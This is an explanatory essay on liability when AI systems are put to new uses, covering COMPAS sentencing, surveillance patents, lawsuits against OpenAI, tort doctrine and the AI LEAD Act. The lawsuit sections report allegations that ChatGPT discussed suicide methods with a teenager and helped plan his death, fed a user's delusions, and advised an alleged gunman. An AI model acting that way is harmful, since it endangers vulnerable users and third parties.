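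An application's label may describe only the programmer's own code, so the model's maker might still be able to enforce a ban that the label omits, but someone who relies on the label will not learn about the ban. The sample is also unusual, because only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and a single popular dataset can account for thousands of chains. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), reported that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that written restrictions often fail to reach the people they are meant for.

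In one recent case, the legal trouble came from an earlier stage, the collection of the data. Books3 was a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, and it circulated under a permissive licence that the books' owners had never granted. A Danish rights organisation forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues connect the dataset to Bartz v. Anthropic, in which authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude. The books had been written for people to read, but a federal court held that training a model on them was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright. It also held that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026.

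### What patents show about surveillance

Licences are weak evidence of what people eventually build. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) looks at patents instead. It covers more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at the leading conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Nature published the study in 2025, and Nature Asia's press release (2025) gives the same main figures.

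A team of six closely analysed 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data the technology could extract: body parts (such as faces), whole bodies, spaces (such as homes and roads), or other traces of people's lives. Data about people featured in 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, and 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents involved bodies or body parts. Only 1% of each dealt solely with something non-human. The rest referred vaguely to "images" or "objects".

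For the whole collection, the researchers searched the patents for words they had judged to indicate surveillance after checking ten patents per word, and they counted any patent with at least one such word as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, but much of that increase reflects the growth of patenting in the field, since the number of papers cited in any patent rose three and a half times, from 664 to 2,327.

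Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. Under this definition, a system that helps a car avoid pedestrians could count as surveillance, as could one that picks out a face in a crowd. They define it this way because scholars of surveillance argue that people censor themselves even when monitoring is only a possibility. But with a definition this broad, the 79% figure does not measure how much research ends up with the police.

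A patent shows that somebody thought an invention worth claiming and explained how it would work, but not that anyone built or sold it. A citation in a patent may only acknowledge background reading. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) carefully states that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies. Patents also miss some real uses, because an army or a police force can run a system without patenting it.

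It is also doubtful how much of this is repurposing. Kalluri and colleagues stress that they relied on uses the researchers and inventors themselves described. When a face-recognition patent cites a face-recognition paper, the research is serving roughly its intended purpose. A change of purpose is more plausible when the paper discusses only objects and the patent is for tracking people. Even then, the paper's wording can mislead. The text of one paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans, but a figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the objects in tiny print.

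### From supervising offenders to sentencing them

Courts provide better evidence of actual use, because judges have to give reasons. The COMPAS program uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of general reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial, each from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012. The scores also went into presentence reports, which judges read before sentencing.

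Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report rated him high on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge mentioned them among his reasons for refusing probation. Loomis's two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

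Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its formula secret. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, which came largely from his criminal record, and could argue that the result was wrong. Information about similar offenders could help a judge tailor a sentence if it was only one consideration among several. And because men and women reoffend at different rates, the court thought a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both.

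But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether officers can supervise someone safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some researchers have asked whether the scores overrate the risk of minority offenders. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

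These limits are hard to apply separately. When a judge is choosing between probation and prison, a finding that officers cannot supervise the offender safely is close to a decision to imprison him. The court accepted the trial judge's later statement that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but a judge defending a sentence is unlikely to say otherwise.

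The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place. The vendor's position has shifted. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, a post on a website about Wisconsin appeals, notes that the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. But *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, on the website of equivant, which now sells COMPAS, presents the ruling as allowing Wisconsin to keep using the tool "to aid judges with sentencing decisions". The company quotes the court's condition about limits and cautions, but like OpenAI with ChatGPT Health, it could now hardly call the use unintended.

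### Why a valid score can mislead

The court called a risk score a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentencing also serves purposes, such as retribution, that have nothing to do with predicting future crime. A score made for one decision can mislead in another even when both concern only future crime, because the same mistake can do much more harm in one than in the other.

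In an invented group of 1,000 offenders, 280 will reoffend if nobody intervenes. A cut-off on the score flags 200 people, of whom 120 would reoffend and 80 would not, and misses the other 160 who will reoffend. Suppose a corrections department gives everyone flagged a place on a treatment programme, while a court using the same cut-off sends them to prison. Suppose also that either measure prevents the new offence, and that a correct decision does no harm. Each new offence does 3 units of harm, a needless place on the programme 1 unit, and a needless prison term 6 units.

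| Use of the cut-off | Harm from needless measures | Harm from missed reoffenders | Total | Total if nobody acts on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 80 × 1 = 80 | 160 × 3 = 480 | 560 | 280 × 3 = 840 |
| Prison | 80 × 6 = 480 | 160 × 3 = 480 | 960 | 280 × 3 = 840 |

The score is equally accurate for the department and the court, but the department does well to use the cut-off and the court would do better to ignore it. If a share p of the flagged people would reoffend, acting on the flag reduces harm only when p × (harm of an offence) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a needless measure). Here p is 0.6, so a needless measure must do less than 1.5 times the harm of an offence. A court could choose a higher cut-off that flags a riskier group, but it would have to decide for itself how bad a needless prison term is, which the department never had to do.

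The example presents prison favorably, but the American Bar Association has warned, as the Wisconsin court noted, that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend when placed among riskier ones.

The change of use also affects who suffers from the errors. The court cited an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputes the analysis. If ProPublica is right, the same disparity that puts more black offenders into unnecessary treatment would also put more of them into prison unnecessarily when the scores are used at sentencing.

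### Which of these cases are function creep?

Critics often call changes like these "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, yet nobody had written a paper analysing it. He defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", or recognised job, that transforms the system without anyone noticing and is therefore open to challenge. The job changes in kind, but at the time the change looks like more of the same. In Koops's view, calling something function creep is a way of demanding the debate that never took place.

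Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face-recognition benchmark, is a good example of a gradual shift in purpose. Programs did poorly on it at first, improved over the years, and eventually became good enough to sell. No one openly decided that a research benchmark should become a sales claim, and the disclaimer came twelve years after the dataset's release. MS-Celeb-1M similarly passed from research into models licensed for commercial use, and the restriction on its use became hard to see along the way. One difficulty with both examples is that a dataset does not process anything by itself, so the "system" has to include the people and programs that use it.

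DukeMTMC is a weaker case. Its creators had surveillance in mind from the start, and other researchers published the cropped version openly, although the people on the campus presumably noticed none of this. Most of the patents in the Kalluri study do not qualify if the research already had the patent's purpose. The use of pirated books to train models does not qualify either, because the change was sudden rather than gradual.

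"Function creep" describes how COMPAS reached the courtroom better than it describes why judges can still use it there. Moving from supervision to punishment was a change in kind, and it began quietly, when scores that officers already used started appearing in reports for judges. But by 2016, Kentucky had passed a law requiring judges to consider risk assessments, other states had similar laws, and Wisconsin's highest court had heard arguments about the practice.

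Arif Kornweitz, in an essay that KIM HfG Karlsruhe's *function creep* summarises, argues that algorithmic systems are built to be multifunctional, so changes of function are normal rather than exceptional. This is persuasive for trained models, which people often publish so that others can adapt them. It is less persuasive for COMPAS, which had a defined purpose and was given to Loomis's judge with a written warning against using it for another.

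## The view that whoever adopts the new use is responsible

On this view, whoever puts a system to a new use is responsible for the results. Eric Loomis's judge cited the COMPAS scores despite the warning, so it is natural to hold the judge responsible for any harm this did, and not Northpointe, which developed the tool. Similarly, hospitals would be responsible for the invented sentences in notes they chose to produce with Whisper, and people who make image add-ons of real women would be responsible for the pictures.

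Some people hold this view because they want lawmakers to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. Others want to protect developers who publish models for anyone to download. Defendants also argue for it, above all OpenAI, which faces dozens of lawsuits over what people did after talking to ChatGPT. A defendant's lawyers will use any argument that might win, so a court filing is weak evidence of what the company believes. But lawsuits test the view against detailed facts, which policy essays seldom do.

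### The case for holding the adopter responsible

The adopter often has more of the control and knowledge that blame requires than the designer does. A hospital decides whether to use a transcription tool built on OpenAI's Whisper. It knows whether its doctors have time to check the notes and which errors would reach a patient. OpenAI can know that Whisper sometimes invents text, but not what happens to a particular note in a particular clinic.

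In 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made a well-known comparison between such models and electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to answer for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or sell motors too weak to be much use, so lawmakers should regulate the bomb and not the motor. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, similarly urged Congress to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

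The comparison with motors suits a model that people download and run themselves, but it suits ChatGPT less well because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, receives every message and can change how the system replies. Makers can't design a tool around its worst user, but they can often make it somewhat safer for everyone, as drug companies did when they put child-resistant caps on medicine bottles.

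Liability might also lead developers to withhold useful models. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in the journal Science in 2024 that liability for downstream harm would especially burden developers of open models, who cannot control how people use a model once its weights are published.

Suppose a developer gives away a model, and a million people each get $50 of value from it, but ten of them each use it to do $1 million of harm. The model does $50 million of good and $10 million of harm, and the developer earns nothing. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would not release the model, and everyone else would be $40 million worse off on balance. A company that charged for access could cover the harm by adding $10 to each customer's bill.

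The same arithmetic also counts against protecting developers from all liability. If the ten users did $6 million of harm each, the model would do more harm than good, but a developer with no liability would have no financial reason to withhold it or to spend $1 million on a safeguard that prevented half the harm. The argument is therefore much stronger against making developers pay for all harm regardless of fault than against making them pay only when they have been careless.

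### A free act as a break in the chain

In court, the view usually takes the form of an argument about causation. Judges first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. That test alone covers far too many people, including the owner and the manufacturer of a ladder that a burglar borrowed to climb into a house. Judges therefore also ask whether the conduct was a "proximate" cause, one close enough to the harm to justify liability.

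The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that judges, like most people, generally stop tracing the causes of a harm when they reach somebody's free, deliberate and informed act. If a burglar uses someone else's ladder, the burglar caused the loss because he chose to burgle, and the ladder's owner merely gave him an opportunity. Lawyers call the burglar's choice an intervening act.

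The argument depends on all of those adjectives. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint does not act freely, and a nurse who gives a drug from a mislabelled bottle does not know what she is giving. The robber and whoever mislabelled the bottle are still responsible.

American law recognises a further exception. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on injuries, a later act does not excuse a defendant if the defendant's conduct was careless because that act was likely. A guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked is not excused by the thief's free choice, because the guard's job was to keep thieves out. A developer who cites a user's choice as a defence can expect a dispute about whether its job included guarding against that kind of choice.

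### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, they alleged wrongful death, defective design and a failure to warn of the chatbot's dangers. Carrier Management (2025) also lists negligence. A claim of defective design is a claim that the product was dangerous even when it worked as planned.

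The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, describes how Adam's use of ChatGPT gradually changed. He first used it for homework, but the conversations became friendlier and he began to write about his life. His parents allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with him, and that by April it was helping him plan his death. They say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Carrier Management reports that after they sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in distress.

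OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company added that Adam had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and got no response.

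OpenAI also blamed the way Adam Raine had used ChatGPT. Its court filing, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes of his death. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent, and they limited the company's liability.

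PC Gamer quotes OpenAI more fully, as claiming that these uses caused the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". With "proximately", OpenAI raises the argument about intervening acts. With "in part", it could also succeed partially, since a California court can reduce an award in proportion to the injured person's own fault instead of refusing it.

The two accounts of the conversations can both be true, because a chat history that runs for months can contain a hundred referrals to crisis lines and also a great deal that made matters worse. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI had tried to prevent this kind of harm. The parents' figures are relevant to whether it should have done more after its own software repeatedly flagged the boy.

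No court had settled that question by December 2026. The case had become part of a much larger proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported in February that the proceeding began when a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. In July, Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 lawsuits and that the litigation could last for years. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

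By December 1 there were 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families and OpenAI still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If the court agrees that it is a service, the families will probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. If it is a product, they may need to prove only that it had a defect that caused the harm.

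### The Florida State University shooting

The argument from intervening acts looks stronger when the user is an adult accused of attacking other people. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on weapons and on where and when he would find the most people. In May 2026, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued Ikner and OpenAI in federal court. According to PBS, she argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate.

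*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, defends OpenAI by arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given "neutral information" in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. On this account, the harm came from the gunman's intention, since almost anyone else would have used the same facts harmlessly.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not shield OpenAI either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

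Joshi and OpenAI mean different things by knowledge. When she sued, Joshi said that "OpenAI knew this would happen", because it had happened before. She meant that the company knew some user would eventually plan an attack with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's defence is about whether it knew of this user and this plan. A company can't warn the police about a particular person without that specific knowledge, but knowing that some user will eventually plan an attack may be enough to require a safer design.

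OpenAI has a good point about warnings. Suppose that 10 million people ask a chatbot about guns in a year and that 10 of them are planning an attack. A detector that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. But a chatbot can decline to answer a question, or stop answering a series of them, even if nobody is sure what the user plans to do. Whether that would have helped here depends on how innocent the questions looked together, which Reason and the prosecutors disagree about. The defence would also be much harder to make in the Raine case, if OpenAI's system did flag one teenager's messages more than 200 times.

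OpenAI could be to blame even if Ikner is guilty. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same death, as when one sells a gun to a man who has said whom he plans to kill. Defenders of the adopter view therefore also have to show that the developer did nothing wrong, or that its wrongdoing was too remote from the harm to count.

### What a ban proves

In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI describes Adam's use as both unauthorised and possibly unforeseeable. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a company seldom forbids uses it does not expect. The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, the referrals to crisis lines and the monitoring system are evidence that OpenAI expected some people to try. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

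There are three reasonable replies. Lawyers routinely list every defence they might need at the start of a case, including ones that conflict, so the word "unforeseeable" may be little more than a precaution. A company can also foresee a kind of use without foreseeing how one person's conversations would go. And if courts treated each ban as an admission, companies would have a reason to write fewer bans, leaving users with less warning.

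The last reply is a good reason not to punish a company for banning a use, but the use was still expected. Hart and Honoré's principle can still apply, since a free act may break the causal chain even when someone foresaw it. Under the American exception, however, an expected act may be what the developer should have guarded against. Much then depends on how a court defines foreseeable misuse, and on whether the terms have any effect on a user who has never read them.

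### Users who are children or ill

Hart and Honoré's principle depends on the adopter acting freely and knowing the relevant facts. Adam Raine was 16, and Mathias Habib, whose family in Lebanon recently joined the coordinated lawsuits, was 15 when he died in April 2026. Another plaintiff, a California man with bipolar disorder, says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

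It is also unclear whether these users adopted a new use at all. Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas he had not asked about. If that is right, he never chose the new use at any particular moment, and the product did much to bring it about. The adopter view is much better suited to a hospital that signs a contract than to a user whose conversations change gradually.

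Defenders of the view can say that a parent is the responsible adult, which is presumably why OpenAI's terms require a parent's consent. Parents do have duties, but a parent who agrees to homework help has not agreed to whatever the child later uses the system for. Mathias's father told reporters that the family had felt his son was "totally safe".

Another reply is that many users who come to harm are adults. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that Zane Shamblin, whose parents sued in November 2025, was 23. Mental illness does not always remove a person's ability to make decisions, and a company that treated every mentally ill adult as incapable would insult many people and deny them something they find useful.

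In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California case, the family of a man who had killed himself sued people they accused of deliberately threatening, harassing and humiliating him. The appeals court reasoned that if a defendant was only careless, a suicide breaks the chain of causation when the person could still understand and control what he was doing, but not when the defendant's conduct had produced an impulse he could not resist. A defendant who intentionally caused serious distress can be liable even without such an impulse. The rule for carelessness makes sense in principle, but applying it requires judging the state of mind of someone who has died. In the ChatGPT cases, much of the evidence will be chat logs, and the two sides already interpret Adam's very differently.

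### Adopters who cannot judge the system

Organisations can also lack the information they need to choose well. The judge in Loomis's case could not inspect the formula behind the scores. A clinic that buys a note-taking tool sees the finished notes but has no easy way to learn how often the underlying model invents a sentence.

Developers were leaving responsibility to users years before ChatGPT appeared. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI systems. Most could name something their company had done to prevent harm, and one team had removed functions from a healthcare product to make it more predictable. But they thought it was ultimately up to users to stay safe, and that doctors, for example, had to make informed decisions with the data they received.

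The same developers thought users would gain little from technical details. One, whose system made suggestions to workers in paper plants, said the workers did not know what happened inside it and did not need to. Another had not spoken to the people who would use his company's system. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that the developers still expected users to judge a system's output critically without understanding how it worked. They compare the attitude to arguments about gun laws. The study cannot show how common the attitude was, because it rests on six interviews, all at Finnish companies or the Finnish branches of international ones, and practice may well have changed since.

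The natural reply is that no organisation has to buy a system it cannot assess. A hospital can try a tool on its own recordings, question the seller, and decline to buy if the answers are poor. Adopting a system without assessing it is a choice, and a large hospital group that did so would deserve much of the blame for errors a simple trial would have exposed.

A trial will probably miss rare errors, though. Suppose a tool adds a dangerous sentence to one note in 5,000. A clinic that carefully checked 200 notes would have about a 4% chance of finding even one. A company that processed a million notes across its customers would have produced about 200 such errors, and would be far better placed to discover the problem if clinicians noticed and corrected them.

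## The view that the developer is responsible for foreseeable uses

Consumer groups, some legal scholars and some US senators think a developer should answer for harm from a use it could foresee, even if it neither intended nor allowed that use. A hospital that relies on Whisper without testing it may be careless, but on this view that does not excuse a company that already knew the model invents sentences.

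This reasoning predates software. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor argued that the company should pay whether or not it had been careless. He wrote that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some dangers that the public cannot. An injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. No other justice joined Traynor's opinion, but the same court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for holding liable whoever could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost.

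Much of this applies to a company like OpenAI. Changing ChatGPT once takes far less work than having millions of parents each learn what the chatbot does and monitor it. OpenAI also earns money from wide use, including uses it did not plan. If it had to pay $5 million for a death, that would be 50 cents for each of 10 million subscribers.

It fits other developers less well. Nabla, which built the medical tool on Whisper, is better placed than OpenAI to catch errors in doctors' notes, and a developer that gives its model away has no subscribers to share the cost and no conversations to read. A developer's knowledge and control are also grounds for making it pay when it neglected a precaution, while its profits and ability to spread the cost are grounds for making it pay even when it did everything right.

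### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind that courts compensate. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. In his formula, an owner who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare B with the amount by which the precaution reduces P × L.

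Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. Because the safeguard costs less than that reduction, leaving it out is careless.

The answer depends heavily on the estimates. This safeguard is worth its price only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points, and a difference that small is very hard to measure for an event that has never happened. The $2 million should also include the harm to legitimate users, such as a nurse whose question about an overdose the chatbot now refuses to answer. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and judges usually ask them instead what a reasonably careful person would have done.

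Even a clearly careless developer can escape liability, because the claimant must usually show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented her injury. In the example, the safeguard would have prevented 80% of such harms, so she can probably show this. But suppose it would have cut the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.55%. A careful developer would still buy it, because it would prevent $2.25 million in expected harm for $2 million. Yet it would have prevented only 45% of the harms, so without evidence particular to her own case, the claimant would lose.

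### Defective design and foreseeable misuse

Claims about defective design concern the product more than the maker's conduct. In many American states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In practice, this involves much the same weighing of costs and risks as judging the maker's conduct. California also allows a jury to find a design defective because the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under both tests, the maker has to consider more than the product's intended purpose.

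General Motors once argued that it had no duty to make its cars safe in a collision, because nobody intends a car to collide. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), since crashes are a predictable result of driving.

*Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a Maryland case, is closer to repurposing. A teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned his friend's neck. Fabergé had presumably never imagined this use, but the court held that a jury could find the company careless for giving no warning, because the company needed only to foresee that its flammable cologne might come near a flame.

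Whether a use counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Every injury is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "someone will come to harm somehow", but almost none is if it is as narrow as "a teenager will scent a candle with cologne". The Maryland court chose a description between these two. At a similar level of generality, OpenAI could plainly foresee that people would rely on Whisper's transcripts where errors are dangerous, since it warned against doing so. It also seems easy to foresee that lonely teenagers will confide in a chatbot.

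A harm being foreseeable is not enough to make the developer liable for it. The maker of a kitchen knife can foresee stabbings but is not liable for them, because a knife that could not stab anyone would be a poor knife. A chatbot, however, can refuse some requests and answer others, so a claimant has more room to propose a better design. A warning may not protect the developer from liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the 1998 successor to the summary of product law that courts had long used, says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

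### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful the defendant was. American courts apply this rule to a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting. In the example of the $2 million safeguard, a developer would buy the safeguard under either rule, but the rule would determine who bears the remaining $1 million of expected harm. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming that every claimant with a good case wins.

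| Rule | Developer's cost without the safeguard | Developer's cost with the safeguard | Cost left to victims with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict liability | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

That last million can determine whether the system should exist. If the system is worth $2.6 million in total and the developer collects all of it, a negligence rule leaves the developer $0.6 million ahead, so it releases the system. But after counting the victims' losses, everyone together is $0.4 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that $0.4 million loss itself and would not release the system. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a negligence rule can make people careful without making them do less of a dangerous activity.

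*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the most developed case for strict liability for AI. Weil notes that developers of advanced systems impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and he expects negligence law to miss many of those risks. A claimant must normally point to a precaution that the developer left out, and nobody yet knows a precaution that makes such systems reliably safe. A court is also unlikely to rule that a careful company would not have built the system. Weil would therefore have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Developers would then have a reason to look for precautions that courts would not think to require.

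Compensation is still limited by what a company can pay. The worst outcomes Weil considers would bankrupt any developer or leave no working court to sue in, so the prospect of paying for them afterwards deters nobody. He therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk before any catastrophe occurs. When a system causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with, and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk.

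Each smaller incident should carry extra damages of qC/n, where q is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, C is its cost and n is the average number of smaller incidents the same conduct produces in a year. In an invented case, a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. With two smaller incidents a year, a court would add $50 million to the compensation in each. Weil would add most where preventing the small incident would also help to prevent the catastrophe. Otherwise a developer might fix only the problems that get it sued and leave the greater danger in place.

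A serious problem is that nobody knows q. Informed people's estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by several orders of magnitude, and if the chance were 1 in 1,000, the extra $50 million would become $5 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so adding $50 million to a $1 million injury would invite an appeal. However, the Court was discussing awards meant as punishment, and Weil's are closer to a price for risk. His argument is stronger for systems that behave in ways nobody wanted than for people who put a well-behaved system to bad use, where a court can often identify a person who did wrong and sometimes a safeguard that would have helped.

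### The AI LEAD Act

Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asks why AI should be different. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes his comparison and lists the bill's supporters. They include parents' groups and an association of trial lawyers, who could get more work if the bill passes, but also Bria AI, a company that develops image generators. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that consumers now have "no clear path to accountability" and that clear liability would reward safe design.

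The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about a product, or supplying one that was defective and "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if it had taken "all possible care".

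A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill ties this requirement to that claim and does not define a "defective condition", so courts would have to decide how much easier a strict liability claim is to prove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually sides with business. The bill departs less from existing product law than its sponsors have suggested in speeches.

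Some of the bill's provisions matter particularly for repurposed systems. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that an unplanned ability was not part of the design. If the developer names no intended use, a court would infer one from the target market and how the system is distributed. For claims about warnings, a court would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. Terms of service could not waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would weaken one of OpenAI's defences in cases like *Raine v. OpenAI*.

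The bill also keeps much of the view that adopters are responsible. A deployer, which here includes someone using a system for herself, would be liable as a developer if she substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. A deployer that had done neither could be dismissed from the case if the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money.

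The National Law Review raises the fair objection that the bill would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier. A new rule cannot change how careful a developer was before it existed. Applying it to earlier harm might still help someone whose claim under state law was doubtful, but that is a reason based on compensation rather than safety.

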